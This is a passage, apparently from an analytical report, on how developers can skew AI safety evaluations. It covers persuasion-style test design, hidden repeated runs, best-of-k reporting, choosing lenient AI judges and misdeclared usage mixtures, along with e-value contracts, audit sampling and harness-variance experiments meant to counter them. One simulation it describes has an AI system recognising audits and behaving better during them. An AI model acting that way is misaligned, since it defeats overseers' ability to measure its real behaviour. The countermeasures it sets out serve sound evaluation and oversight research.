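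The developer's best test passes every safe model and lets some unsafe ones through. If it passes a fraction *x* of unsafe models, the probability that a model that passes is safe is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3*x*). Setting this to 0.9 gives *x* = 7/27, or about 26%. The total chance of approval is 0.7 + 0.3 × 7/27, or about 78%.

No test can do better against this decision-maker. Bayes's rule requires that confidence after the test, averaged over all results, equal the 70% that both sides started with. If the developer wins approval with probability *p*, confidence is at least 90% in those cases and at least zero in the others, so 0.9*p* cannot exceed 0.7, and *p* cannot exceed about 0.78. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove the general version with a graph of the sender's payoff at each level of the receiver's belief. They draw the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the graph, and its height at the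 starting belief is the most the sender can obtain. Here the payoff is 0 below 90% confidence and 1 at 90% or above, so the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at zero confidence to 1 at 90%, and its height at 70% is about 0.78.

The developer gets all the benefit of the test. In 100 such cases, the decision-maker releases 70 safe models, for a gain of 70, and about 7.8 unsafe ones, which cancel that gain because each causes a loss of 9. The decision-maker would do equally well by blocking every model, and would gain 70 with a perfect test.

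In practice, such a test could avoid false alarms entirely but give the model too few attempts or too little help to reveal some dangerous abilities. The developer could publish the test's full configuration and true result. Hiding an unfavourable result would gain it nothing, because a decision-maker who knows which test the developer ran would infer the result from the silence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that allowing the sender to conceal results like this does not change the possible outcomes.

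They also found that a receiver whose interests are closer to the sender's may get less information. The example shows how this could happen with a decision-maker who is keener on release and so needs less confidence to approve:

| Confidence needed for approval | Chance of approval under the developer's best test | Unsafe models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 12% |
| 90% | 78% | 26% |
| 80% | 88% | 58% |
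| 70% | 100% | 100% |

At 70%, the developer has no reason to offer an informative test, because the decision-maker will approve without one. A chief executive eager to release may therefore see weaker evidence than a cautious regulator would, even when the same team designs the tests for both.

### Who gains from a tie

The developer's best test leaves the decision-maker indifferent between approving and rejecting a model that passes. If a pass raised the decision-maker's confidence above 90%, the developer could let a few more unsafe models pass and still win approval. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender wants, so the 78% figure depends on the decision-maker approving the model when indifferent.

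A rule that breaks ties against release hardly changes this. The developer can make the test slightly stricter, so that confidence after a pass is 90.1%. The chance of approval then falls from 77.8% to 77.7%, and about 26% of unsafe models still pass.

The rule matters much more if the developer has only a few tests to choose from. Suppose it can use either of these:

| Test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | All models that pass | Confidence after a pass |
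|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 81% | 21% | 63% | 90% |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 44% | 97% |

If ties favour release, the developer chooses the lenient test and wins approval 63% of the time. If ties go against release, passing the lenient test no longer wins approval, so the developer chooses the strict test and its chance of approval falls to 44%. The decision-maker gains from this change, because 100 cases are worth about 28 overall under the strict test and nothing, as before, under the lenient one. However, the numbers in this example were chosen to produce an exact tie. With a handful of real tests, confidence after a pass would rarely be exactly 90%, so the tie-breaking rule would rarely have any effect.

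Near ties are a bigger practical problem for the developer, because it seldom knows exactly how much confidence the decision-maker requires. In *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents*, Collina, Roth and Shao (2023) point out that it is reasonable to assume a regulator will break an exact tie in a drug company's favour, but much less reasonable to assume it will give up even a small gain to help the company. In the example, a test designed for a 90% requirement would never win approval from a decision-maker who requires 91%.

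Collina and colleagues study "stable" policies, under which any response other than the receiver's best one would either leave the receiver substantially worse off or make little difference to the sender. They show how to construct near-optimal stable policies when there are only two possible states, such as safe and unsafe, but also give a more complicated game in which none exists. A developer could apply the idea by aiming for 92% confidence, which would give it about a 76% chance of approval and let about 20% of unsafe models pass. Uncertainty about the requirement therefore gives the developer a reason to choose a somewhat better test, at little loss to itself.

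### Running tests in private

The 78% figure also assumes that the developer runs its chosen test once. The developer might instead repeat the test secretly, with independent errors each time, and report any pass. Two runs would raise the share of unsafe models that pass at least once from 26% to 45% and lower the confidence that a pass justifies to 84%. Five runs would raise the share to 78% and lower the confidence to 75%. A decision-maker who suspects even one extra run should reject a result that would have been just good enough from a single run.

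Suspicion of this kind can leave the decision-maker better off than public testing would. In Herresthal's example, a developer that always wants approval can run up to two tests. Suppose each test is right 80% of the time, with the starting confidence of 70% and the 90% requirement used above. One favourable result raises confidence to just over 90%. If testing is public, the developer stops after a favourable first result, since a second test could only hurt its case. If testing is private, the developer runs both tests, and the decision-maker responds by requiring two favourable results.

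| Situation | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved | Value of 100 cases to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing, and the developer stops after a good first result | 80% | 20% | 2 |
| Private testing, and the decision-maker requires two good results | 64% | 4% | 34 |
| Private testing, but the decision-maker believes there was one test | 96% | 36% | −30 |

The developer hides results in both private cases. A decision-maker who expects this gets more evidence than before. A decision-maker who doesn't expect it would do better to block every model.

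Two other models reach a similar conclusion about a decision-maker who anticipates hidden tests. In *Disclosure of research results* (Henry, 2009), a sender chooses how much costly research to do and can then report the findings selectively. When the receiver cannot observe the amount of research, the sender does more of it to have more findings to choose from. The receiver anticipates this, so the sender has to disclose everything to avoid suspicion and ends up worse off than if the research had been observable. Henry concludes that the extra research can benefit society, in which case mandatory disclosure can do harm. He also identifies cases in which the sender withholds evidence, which makes mandatory disclosure more attractive.

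In Felgenhauer and Loerke's *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation* (2017), the sender can design each experiment as well as hide its outcome. In the equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both sides, the receiver gets better information than when experiments are public, and the sender succeeds less often. According to Herresthal, the sender runs a single, more informative test, because a bad result from such a test would make further attempts pointless. The receiver can therefore believe that the sender ran only one.

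Private testing does more damage when tests are cheap and the reward for approval is high. Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) found in *Strategic private experimentation* that a sender who can hide unfavourable results may persuade the receiver by showing enough favourable ones, if each is precise enough. But a sender who can show only a limited number of results and has too much at stake cannot persuade the receiver.

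A simplified calculation with the earlier 200-prompt test shows why. A model with a 6% failure rate passes a run about 34% of the time, and a model with a 3% rate passes about 96% of the time. Suppose each run costs $1,000 and release is worth $1 million to the developer. A developer that knows its model fails 6% of the time can collect 20 passes in about 59 runs, for $59,000. Twenty passes therefore prove very little. The decision-maker would have to ask for about 341 passes to make collecting them cost this developer as much as release is worth. The developer of the 3% model could supply 341 passes for about $355,000. If the decision-maker has time to read only 20 results, the developer of the safer model cannot distinguish itself by showing favourable runs.

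### When openness discourages testing

Herresthal's main result concerns a developer that, like the decision-maker, wants to avoid releasing an unsafe model, but is less cautious. Both would release a model they knew to be safe and block one they knew to be unsafe, so they disagree only when the evidence is inconclusive. The developer can run a limited number of tests, one after another. In one version of the setup, the decision-maker sees every result. In the other, the developer tests privately and can hide results but not forge them.

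Suppose a developer and a decision-maker are both initially 92% confident that a model is safe. The decision-maker requires 90% confidence to release it, and the developer only 60%. The developer can run up to three tests, each of which is right 70% of the time. One bad result lowers confidence to 83%, two to 68%, and three to 48%.

If the results are public, the developer runs no tests. After two bad results, the decision-maker would block the model whatever the third test found, while the developer would still want to release it at 68%. The developer would agree with blocking only after a third bad result, and the benefit of blocking in that case does not make up for the releases it would lose. The decision-maker therefore approves the model on the initial 92%.

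If testing is private, the developer runs all three tests and reports one good result if it has any. If all three are bad, it discloses them. The decision-maker knows that the developer may be hiding two bad results, but still has 94% confidence in the model and approves it. Some of the approved models have two bad results and one good one, and the decision-maker would have blocked them after seeing all three. Even so, both sides gain from private testing, because it catches some of the unsafe models.

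The comparison changes if the decision-maker can insist on all three tests and see every result:

| Arrangement | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Value of 100 cases to the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public results, developer chooses whether to test | 100% | 100% | 20 |
| Private results, developer chooses whether to test | 97% | 66% | 42 |
| Public results, three compulsory tests | 78% | 22% | 57 |

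Private testing is better than no testing, but worse for the decision-maker than compulsory tests with full disclosure. Herresthal's result is therefore an argument against disclosure rules that let the developer avoid testing, but it is only weak support for secrecy where the decision-maker can require particular tests.

It also depends on the developer learning something from the tests. Herresthal describes a model by Janssen in which the sender already knows the truth and runs tests only to convince the receiver, who never does better under hidden testing. A large AI developer is probably between these two cases, because it knows some things about its model before testing but not everything. For instance, it may know from training and internal use that a model is good at hacking, but still be unsure whether the model could complete a real attack.

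### Showing the best of a known number of results

A decision-maker who knows that a reported score is the best of ten can correct for the selection, and may even learn more from that score than from a single run picked at random. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when the selected score is more informative. In the simplest version of the model, each result equals the true value plus random error. The sender draws *k* results and shows the highest to an evaluator who knows *k*.

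Showing only the highest of several results overstates performance on average, but the evaluator can subtract the expected overstatement. The effect of selection on the decision then depends on how much the highest result varies. With normally distributed errors, very high values are so rare that the highest results tend to fall close together. The standard deviation of the best of ten is about 0.59 times that of a single result, so the best of ten is more informative. Exponentially distributed errors produce extreme values more often, which raises the ratio to about 1.24, and selection harms the evaluator. With errors from the Gumbel distribution, selection adds a constant to the result without changing its variation, so it doesn't affect the quality of the decision.

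More selection always helps the evaluator if the logarithm of −log *F* is concave, and always harms the evaluator if it is convex, where *F*(*e*) is the probability that an error is at most *e*. For the Gumbel distribution, this function is a straight line, which is both concave and convex, so more selection neither helps nor harms.

In the 200-prompt test, a limit of 4 failures in the best of ten runs lets the 3% model pass as often as a limit of 10 failures in a single run, but cuts the 6% model's chance of passing from 34% to 6%. The decision-maker has to know that there were ten runs to set the stricter limit.

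Di Tillio and colleagues compare a selected result with the same number of random ones, rather than with all the developer's results. If errors are normal, the average of ten results has a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of a single result. The best of a thousand results is less precise than that average, with a standard deviation about 0.35 times that of a single result. As the sample grows, the best result would eventually reveal the true value, but very slowly. The calculation also requires independent errors, which runs on the same prompts do not have.

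Truncation, a different kind of selection in which the evaluator sees only results beyond a fixed cut-off, harms the evaluator even when errors are normally distributed. A developer truncates the evidence when it repeats a test until the model passes and then reports only that run. Every model with some chance of passing will eventually pass, so the pass provides no information, though the margin might. A decision-maker can learn from the best of ten runs but should be much more wary of a result obtained by repeating the test until the model passed, and the two can look identical in a published report.

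### How the assumptions fit AI releases

In the persuasion model, the developer must commit to a test before seeing its result. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite medical research as an especially clear example, because major journals require researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients, and companies submit drug trial designs to the FDA in advance. AI developers have more freedom, even at OpenAI, which sets some thresholds in advance. Models of private testing better describe a team that can see a score, change the prompts and test again.

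Even without commitment, the persuasion calculation gives an upper limit on what the sender can gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can never gain more in any other communication game with the same players than in theirs. In the example with 70% starting confidence and a 90% requirement, a developer can therefore win approval at most 78% of the time, however it hides runs and selects results, if the decision-maker understands what it is doing.

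That limit disappears if the decision-maker misunderstands how the developer produced the evidence. Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as being about decision-makers who know how the information was produced and respond to it rationally. A board member with a long report and a few days to read it may not know that the headline score is the best of several, or how many scores it was chosen from. The earlier example, in which an unsafe model nearly always passes on the best of ten runs, depends on the decision-maker not knowing this.

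Decision-makers can also err by trusting too little. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, studied self-driving cars that signal to human drivers at junctions. They assumed that a driver's belief moves toward the one Bayes's rule would give, in proportion to the driver's trust. Below a minimum level of trust, no signal can change what the driver does. In the release example, a decision-maker whose belief moved less than two-thirds of the way to the Bayesian one would block the model even after a perfect test. If it moved 80% of the way, the developer would have to offer a better test, one where a pass justified 95% confidence that the model was safe. That test would let through only 12% of unsafe models.

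The assumption that the developer and the decision-maker start with the same estimate of a model's safety is perhaps the least realistic, because the developer has seen the training runs and informal trials and the decision-maker often has not. Suppose the decision-maker initially thinks a model has a 70% chance of being safe, but only half of such models are. The developer's best test then passes 63% of models. The decision-maker believes 90% of those are safe, but only 79% are. A developer that knew the true share could benefit from this mistake without hiding any test results.

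Collina and colleagues ask where a common estimate would come from in a complex, changing world. Building on work by Camara and colleagues, they replace that estimate with forecasts and assumptions about how well the receiver learns over many rounds. This approach suits a regulator that judges a long series of similar products and finds out how each turned out. It suits frontier AI less well because major releases are few, each model differs from the last, and a dangerous ability may never appear in public.

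Most of these economic models also assume that the developer does not forge results. Fabrication is risky for a company, but a decision-maker who has only the developer's report cannot easily check for it. Some of the most important tests use versions of an AI model with its safety refusals removed, which outsiders generally cannot obtain. Scoring can also mislead the decision-maker. If the developer chooses an AI judge after seeing how several judges mark the same answers, the decision-maker cannot tell that stricter judges failed the model, even if every mark in the report is genuine.

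## Approval rules designed for a strategic developer

In Bayesian persuasion, the developer designs the test and the decision-maker responds. A decision-maker with enough authority can instead announce the release rule first, and can choose one under which a developer with an unsafe model does better by not applying. Economists call the party that sets the rule the principal and the party that responds the agent. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to statistical tests, with drug approval as its main example.

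### When a worthless product is worth testing

Suppose a company knows that its drug doesn't work. A trial costs $10 million, and a worthless drug has a 5% chance of passing. If approval brings a profit of $100 million, the company would lose an average of $5 million by testing the drug (0.05 × $100 million − $10 million), so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the company would gain an average of $40 million by testing the same drug, so it runs the trial.

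An approval means much less in the second case. Bates and colleagues suppose that an effective drug has an 80% chance of passing and that there are 20 worthless drugs for every effective one. If companies test them all, about 56% of the approved drugs will be worthless.

A company loses money on average by testing a worthless product if the false-positive rate (the chance that such a product passes) is below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. For a drug with a $10 million trial and a $1 billion profit from approval, that threshold is 1%. At a rate of 0.5%, the company would lose an average of $5 million by testing a worthless drug.

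Bates and colleagues checked this condition for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They simplified the agency's practice to three rules and assumed that trials cost $50 million in total. They chose a low figure because a company that was bluffing would run small, cheap trials.

| Simplified rule | Chance that a placebo passes | Average profit from testing a placebo: approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
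|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials, and both must succeed | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −$45 million | about $0 | $450 million |
| Two trials, and either may succeed | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The third rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a statistically significant result and one without. The FDA knew about both trials. A company that secretly ran two trials and reported only the successful one would have the same 4.9% chance of getting a placebo approved, while the regulator believed the chance was 2.5%.

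These figures leave out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which make bluffing less attractive. The calculation therefore shows when the approval rule alone would deter a bluff, but it is not evidence that companies test placebos.

### Why cheap, hidden repeats weaken the deterrent

A drug company that wants another chance at approval has to recruit more patients. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a company that repeated a $10 million trial until a worthless drug passed would need 200 trials on average. Those trials would cost $2 billion, more than the $1 billion profit from approval.

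An automated test of an AI model is different because most of the cost may go into building the test. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on preparation and $10,000 on each run, and an unsafe model has a one-in-200 chance of passing each run. If the runs are independent, the developer needs 200 of them on average, so it spends about $12 million on average to get an unsafe model approved, for a profit of $1 billion. To deter this, the decision-maker would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 per run.

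The deterrent therefore depends on the cost of one more attempt, not the cost of the whole testing programme. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) acknowledge in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* that a well-chosen threshold discourages p-hacking (adjusting or selecting results until they are statistically significant) only to the extent that collecting data is costly. P-hacking also requires the developer to hide its failed runs, since a decision-maker who knew about them could set a rule for the whole series.

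### Contracts built on e-values

With a fixed threshold, the regulator has to know how much the company stands to gain. Bates and colleagues avoid this by making the company's permitted profit depend on the strength of its evidence. They measure that strength with an e-value, a non-negative test statistic whose expected value is at most one under the null hypothesis (Ramdas and Wang, 2025, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*). Here the null hypothesis is that the product is worthless.

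A test with a 5% false-positive rate gives a simple e-value. A pass counts as 20 and a failure as 0, so a worthless product scores 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average. If the false-positive rate is 1%, a pass can count as 100.

Under the contract, the company chooses an e-value from those the regulator allows, pays for the trial, runs it, and receives a licence to earn at most the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value obtained. With a $10 million trial and the 5% test, a pass lets the company earn up to $200 million. A worthless drug has a 5% chance of earning that amount, which averages $10 million and equals the cost of the trial. An effective drug with an 80% chance of passing earns an average of $150 million after the cost of the trial.

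A company that expects a $1 billion market would prefer the 1% test, because a pass would let it earn the full amount. If the test results are normally distributed, the effective drug would pass this test about 56% of the time and earn an average of about $550 million. The company therefore has an incentive to choose the false-positive rate that suits its market, and the regulator doesn't need to know the market's size. Bates and colleagues prove that a contract of this type removes all expected profit from worthless products if and only if every licence it offers is an e-value multiplied by the cost of the trial.

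The contract requires a regulator that can limit profits, which the FDA does not do. For an AI model, a decision-maker might instead limit the number of customers or the tools the model may use, and relax these limits as evidence accumulates.

The 200-prompt test from earlier sections can also produce an e-value. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the model gives unsafe answers to at least 5% of prompts, and the developer claims a rate of 3%. The e-value starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.97/0.95 for each safe answer and by 0.03/0.05 for each unsafe one. It averages 1 if the model's true rate is exactly 5%, and about 0.43 if the true rate is 6%.

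| Unsafe answers | Number of prompts | E-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 65 |
| 4 | 200 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 200 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 2,000 | about 17,000 |

The rows with 6 and 60 unsafe answers both have a measured rate of 3%, but the larger test gives far stronger evidence. Bates and colleagues point out that e-values typically grow exponentially with sample size, so a company with a good product can usually collect enough evidence to earn its full profit.

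### Averaging attempts or choosing the largest

If a developer runs the 5% test ten times on a worthless product, the e-value from each run has an expected value of 1, and so does the mean of the ten. This holds even if the runs use the same prompts and share the same errors, because correlation between runs doesn't change the expected value of their mean.

The largest of the ten e-values is 20 if at least one run passes. With independent runs, that happens 40% of the time, so the largest e-value averages 8. A developer with a licence based on that value would earn an average of $80 million from a worthless product. If each run cost $10 million, the ten runs would cost $100 million and the developer would lose money on average. If the first run cost $10 million and the other nine cost almost nothing, the developer would gain about $70 million on average.

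Multiplying the ten e-values is also possible, but only when each run uses fresh, independent data:

| Way of combining ten e-values | Average for a worthless product, independent runs | Average for a worthless product, identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Largest | 8 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | about 500 billion |

The mean is therefore the safe choice for a decision-maker who doesn't know how strongly the runs are correlated. A developer with one excellent result and nine poor ones gets less credit under the mean, because a single pass in ten runs counts as 2 instead of 20. But the developer can undo this by leaving the nine failures out of the report. A decision-maker can use e-values to combine the reported runs, but not to detect hidden ones.

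### Stopping when the evidence looks good

Developers often look at results during testing and decide whether to continue. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) extend the contract to this situation in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*. They use an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is a valid e-value whenever the developer stops, provided the decision to stop uses only results already seen. When the developer receives one payment at the end, a contract makes bluffing unprofitable under every stopping rule if and only if its payments, divided by the entry cost, form an e-process.

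Their model suits automated AI tests in one respect, because the developer pays only once, on entry, so the guarantee doesn't depend on each round being expensive. Bates and colleagues also described a contract with several rounds, which can include a cost for each round but must fix the maximum number of rounds in advance.

The rules change if the developer can keep rewards earned during testing. Evidence for a worthless product can rise by luck and then fall, and a reward based on its highest point would ignore the fall. The chance that the evidence ever reaches a level *a* is at most 1/*a*, so it can reach 10 with a chance of up to 10% and 100 with a chance of up to 1%. Under this limit, the average highest point can still grow without bound as testing continues.

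Chugg and colleagues therefore limit the payments the regulator can promise. When the product is worthless, a promise to pay *r* once the evidence reaches level *a* costs the regulator at most *r*/*a* on average, and these costs must not add up to more than the entry cost. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could promise $50 million when the evidence first reaches 10 and another $500 million when it reaches 100, since each promise uses $5 million of the limit. A contract that paid only at the end could pay $1 billion for evidence of 100.

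They also describe "adjusters", formulas that convert the highest point of a running total into a safe reward. One takes the square root and subtracts 1, so a peak of 100 counts as 9. A decision-maker who receives only the best result from a long series of tests could discount it this way if the developer kept all the data in a single running total. A developer that secretly restarted the total after poor results would again be choosing the largest of several e-values.

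Other researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI. Chugg and colleagues mention work by Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar on contracts that protect an AI service's customers from a provider that secretly substitutes a weaker model.

### What the drug data can and cannot support

Hossain and colleagues let the company choose the size of its trial as well as whether to run one. The company pays a fixed cost plus a cost per patient. If its drug is worse than the existing treatment, it chooses the smallest trial allowed, because a small trial is cheaper and its noisier results give the drug a better chance of passing by luck. A company with a better drug may pay for a larger trial to make a pass more likely.

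They show that there is a level of strictness at which a company with a drug exactly as good as the existing treatment breaks even. A rule that strict already deters companies with inferior drugs, so a stricter one prevents no more false approvals and only keeps out or rejects good drugs. A regulator may want a looser rule, even though it would allow some false approvals.

Regulators can misjudge the effect of such a change if they look only at the drugs that companies submit. In one of the simulations, loosening the rule raised the failure rate among effective drugs in trials, because companies with slightly better drugs began to apply and often failed. But the total number of effective drugs that did not reach the market fell.

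Hossain and colleagues used public estimates for cancer drugs, heart drugs and vaccines, and found that in each group the common threshold of 0.05 was close to the critical threshold at about the median revenue. For heart drugs, they used a median fixed cost of $141 million and a median revenue of about $3.6 billion. A trial with 300 patients at roughly $130,000 each would bring the total cost to about $180 million, or 5% of that revenue. For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, they put the critical threshold between 0.1 and 0.2.

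These thresholds are much looser than those of Bates and colleagues, largely because the fixed costs include research and development. Including those costs makes sense if the company decides whether to develop the drug after learning the approval rule. If it has already developed the drug, only the remaining cost of the trial affects its decision. A $50 million trial for a drug worth $5 billion gives a threshold of 1%.

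By the time an AI developer runs the final evaluations, it has usually already paid to train the model and cannot recover the money by withholding the model. A decision-maker who counted a $500 million training cost as part of the cost of applying for approval would greatly overestimate how much that cost deters the developer from applying. The relevant cost may be a few thousand dollars of computing time.

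### Developers that are unsure of their product

The threshold in the drug example deters a company that knows its product is worthless. But companies are rarely certain, and a trial can be worthwhile even if the company thinks its product has only a small chance of working. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) calculates how many approved products could be worthless when companies act on their own estimates of that chance.

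With the $10 million trial, the $1 billion profit and the stricter false-positive rate of 0.5%, a company can expect to profit from testing a drug that it believes has only a 0.7% chance of working. If an effective drug would pass 80% of the time, the overall chance of approval is 0.993 × 0.005 + 0.007 × 0.8, or about 1.06%, just above the 1% needed to break even. If every applicant were in this position, 47% of the approved drugs would be ineffective.

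A company that applies must expect at least a 1% chance of approval, so the regulator can infer something about the company's confidence. The inference is weak in this example because false positives can contribute up to half a percentage point of that 1%. The regulator can therefore conclude only that no more than about half of the approved drugs are worthless. To keep that share below 10%, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, ten times stricter than the threshold that deters a company certain of failure.

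Risk aversion makes a company less willing to run trials. In one of Shi and colleagues' simulated settings, a company has 20 units of wealth, a trial costs 10 and approval brings 100. A company that cares only about average profit will test a worthless product if the false-positive rate is above 10%. With the strongest risk aversion they simulate, the rate would have to be above about 22%, because a failed trial would cost the company half its wealth. A regulator that overlooked this might set a rule so strict that nobody applied.

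Large AI developers can easily afford a test, so this effect gives a decision-maker little reason to relax the rule. Shi and colleagues also find that a looser threshold is acceptable when worthless products earn less than good ones. Ineffective drugs plausibly do earn less, since doctors may stop prescribing them. But an AI model that helps attackers as well as ordinary customers might earn as much as a safe one until someone misuses it.

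### Penalising a false account of how people use the system

A developer can also make an AI system look safer by misdescribing how it will be used. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) considers a deployer, the company that puts the system into service. The deployer declares what share of tasks will fall into each category, and an auditor tests the system on that mixture. A certificate states that the failure rate is below a limit.

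Suppose 60% of real tasks are general questions, where the system fails 2% of the time, and 40% are medical questions, where it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 5.2%, just above a limit of 5%. If the deployer declares that 80% of tasks are general and 20% are medical, the failure rate in the audit falls to 3.6%. In an audit of 400 tasks that allows at most 11 failures, as in deVadoss's simulations, the false declaration raises the chance of a certificate from about 1% to 22%.

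DeVadoss proposes a penalty based on the tasks that people actually bring to the system, which a cloud provider or app store, for example, would observe. For each task, the observer gives the task's category a value of 1 and every other category 0, then adds up the squared differences between these values and the declared shares. The deployer pays the average of these sums multiplied by a penalty weight. On average, the charge is lowest when the declared shares are the true ones.

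In the example, the false declaration raises the average charge by 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 times the weight. If the certificate is worth 1, the deployer gains about 0.21 from the false declaration before the charge, so it loses on average by making it once the weight is above about 2.6.

A deployer can still gain from a smaller lie. Declaring 61% and 39% raises the chance of a certificate by about 0.23 percentage points, while the extra penalty, at a weight of 10, is equivalent to only 0.20 points. DeVadoss proves that if a small lie improves the chance of certification at all, no finite penalty weight makes exact honesty the best choice, because the gain from such a lie is roughly proportional to its size and the penalty is proportional to its square. As the weight increases, the amount of failure that a deployer can hide shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the weight.

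Even an honest deployer would pay this charge, because no single task matches a mixture of categories. In the example, its average charge would be 0.48 times the weight, which at a weight of 10 is nearly five times the value of the certificate. The deployers in deVadoss's model cannot opt out, but real ones might. A regulator could fix this by refunding the same fixed amount to everyone, which would not change the incentive to be honest.

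To estimate the size of the effect, deVadoss simulated 500 worlds, each with eight categories of use and randomly chosen failure rates. The true failure rate was above the limit in 421 of them.

| Penalty weight | Worlds where honesty was the deployer's best choice | Overall chance of a certificate | Chance of a certificate when the true rate was over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 48% | 0.457 |
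| 1 | 38% | 38% | 0.342 |
| 2 | 62% | 22% | 0.150 |
| 5 | 82% | 7% | 0.012 |
| 10 | 88% | 4% | 0.002 |
| 20 | 91% | 3% | 0.002 |

The rate of unsupported claims fell from 0.457 without a penalty to 0.002 at the highest penalty weight, the same rate as under fully honest declarations. Most of this reduction had occurred by a weight of 5. However, the audit was hard to pass even for good systems. Judging from the figures, fewer than one in five deployments that met the limit received a certificate at the highest weight.

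DeVadoss wrote the simulation after drafting the theory and did not test any real AI system. Its results illustrate how the penalty works under the chosen assumptions but are not evidence of how often deployers misdescribe use.

Another simulation models deployers that withdraw a system and reapply, up to 24 times. When unacceptable versions failed at exactly the 5% limit, repeating the same test at each application gave at least one false certificate in 23% of the sequences. Halving the permitted error rate at each application reduced this to 1%, but it also reduced the share of acceptable versions that received certificates from 94% to 21%.

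To prevent a system from behaving better during an audit, DeVadoss proposes that the auditor secretly choose a random sample of real tasks before they arrive and publish an encrypted record of the choice. In the simulation, a system with a 6% failure rate had a 74% chance of receiving a false certificate when it could always recognize the audit, and a 0.2% chance under the proposal. DeVadoss acknowledges two attacks that the proposal cannot prevent. One concerns adjudication, the process of deciding which outcomes count as failures. A deployer that controls adjudication can count failures as successes, even if the sample is perfectly random.

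The other gap is that use can change after the audit. A medical assistant that answers simple questions well may attract patients with harder ones, and so change the mixture of questions it receives. The penalty would then fall on the deployer for a change that it did not declare but may have caused. This might be fair if the deployer expected the change, but otherwise it would punish the deployer for an honest declaration that had gone out of date.

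### What an internal committee could use

A company's internal committee can block or delay a release, but it can rarely fine the team that reports to it. The team doesn't pay for its tests with its own money, and its members may gain a lot from a release through bonuses, promotion or pride in their work. The calculation based on cost and profit therefore offers little protection inside a company. A request for approval is also weak evidence of the team's confidence, because the team would normally submit every model it finished.

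The committee could discourage the team from submitting unsafe models by imposing a waiting period after each failed test. If the delay reduces the value of a release to the team by 2%, a false-positive rate just under 2% would remove the gain from submitting a model the team knows to be unsafe. But the committee can impose the delay only for failures it knows about, so a team that can hide its failures would have another reason to do so.

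E-values are more useful because they work without fines or profit limits. If an unsafe model's expected e-value is at most 1, its chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. A committee could approve a model only when the mean e-value of all its recorded runs is at least 20, and an unsafe model would pass no more than 5% of the time. The number of runs wouldn't matter as long as the team fixed it in advance. If the team wanted to stop as soon as the results looked good, the committee could use an e-process instead.

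This protection makes approval harder to obtain with a small test. In the 200-prompt test, an e-value of 20 requires two failures or fewer, and a model with a true failure rate of 3% would achieve that in a single run only about 6% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the same model would reach an e-value of 20 about 95% of the time. The committee would also need a complete record of the runs, preferably one that the testing software creates automatically and the team cannot edit.

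A company can partly replace deVadoss's penalty with a simpler check. It can ask the team for a failure rate for each category of use, then weight those rates by each category's share of use in the company's own records. In the example with general and medical questions, this would reveal the 5.2% failure rate whatever mixture the team had declared. The company would have to repeat the calculation as use changed, and before a first release it would have only forecasts or records from similar products. It would also need people outside the team to mark the answers, because weighting can't correct a failure that the team has recorded as a success.

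## Experiments that test the same models under different configurations

The calculations so far assume that a developer has several results to choose from. Researchers have measured how much those results can differ by testing the same models on the same questions while varying the layout of the questions, the software around the model, the randomness of its answers and how the answers were scored.

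### Letters, digits and first place

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four public benchmarks in 26 configurations. The models had 3 to 70 billion parameters and were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. In 24 of the configurations, the model wrote an answer and software read it. These configurations combined six orders of the answer options with four prompt formats: letters with full stops, letters in brackets, digits, and an explicit request for the letter of the answer. The other two used likelihood scoring, in which software calculates how probable the model finds each option and selects the most probable one. All 26 resemble configurations in published evaluations. The models answered without randomness, so luck in sampling does not explain the differences between configurations.

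Gemma 4 31B came first in 16 configurations and Qwen3 14B in 8, usually by clear margins (median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions, respectively). Two other models each came first in one configuration, but by only one and three questions, which are statistical ties.

The split between Gemma and Qwen came mostly from the labels on the options. Gemma won all 12 configurations in the two plain letter formats, and Qwen won all six with digits. When the prompt explicitly asked for a letter, Gemma won four times and Qwen twice, by 7 to 27 questions. Likelihood scoring changed the order more. Mixtral 8x7B rose from 11th in the standard configuration to first in one of the two likelihood configurations, while Gemma fell to ninth in one and tenth in the other.

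| Model | Standard configuration | Lowest of 26 | Highest of 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.0% | 30.6% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.2% | 52.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.9% | 55.9% | 80.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 62.9% | 47.6% | 66.1% |
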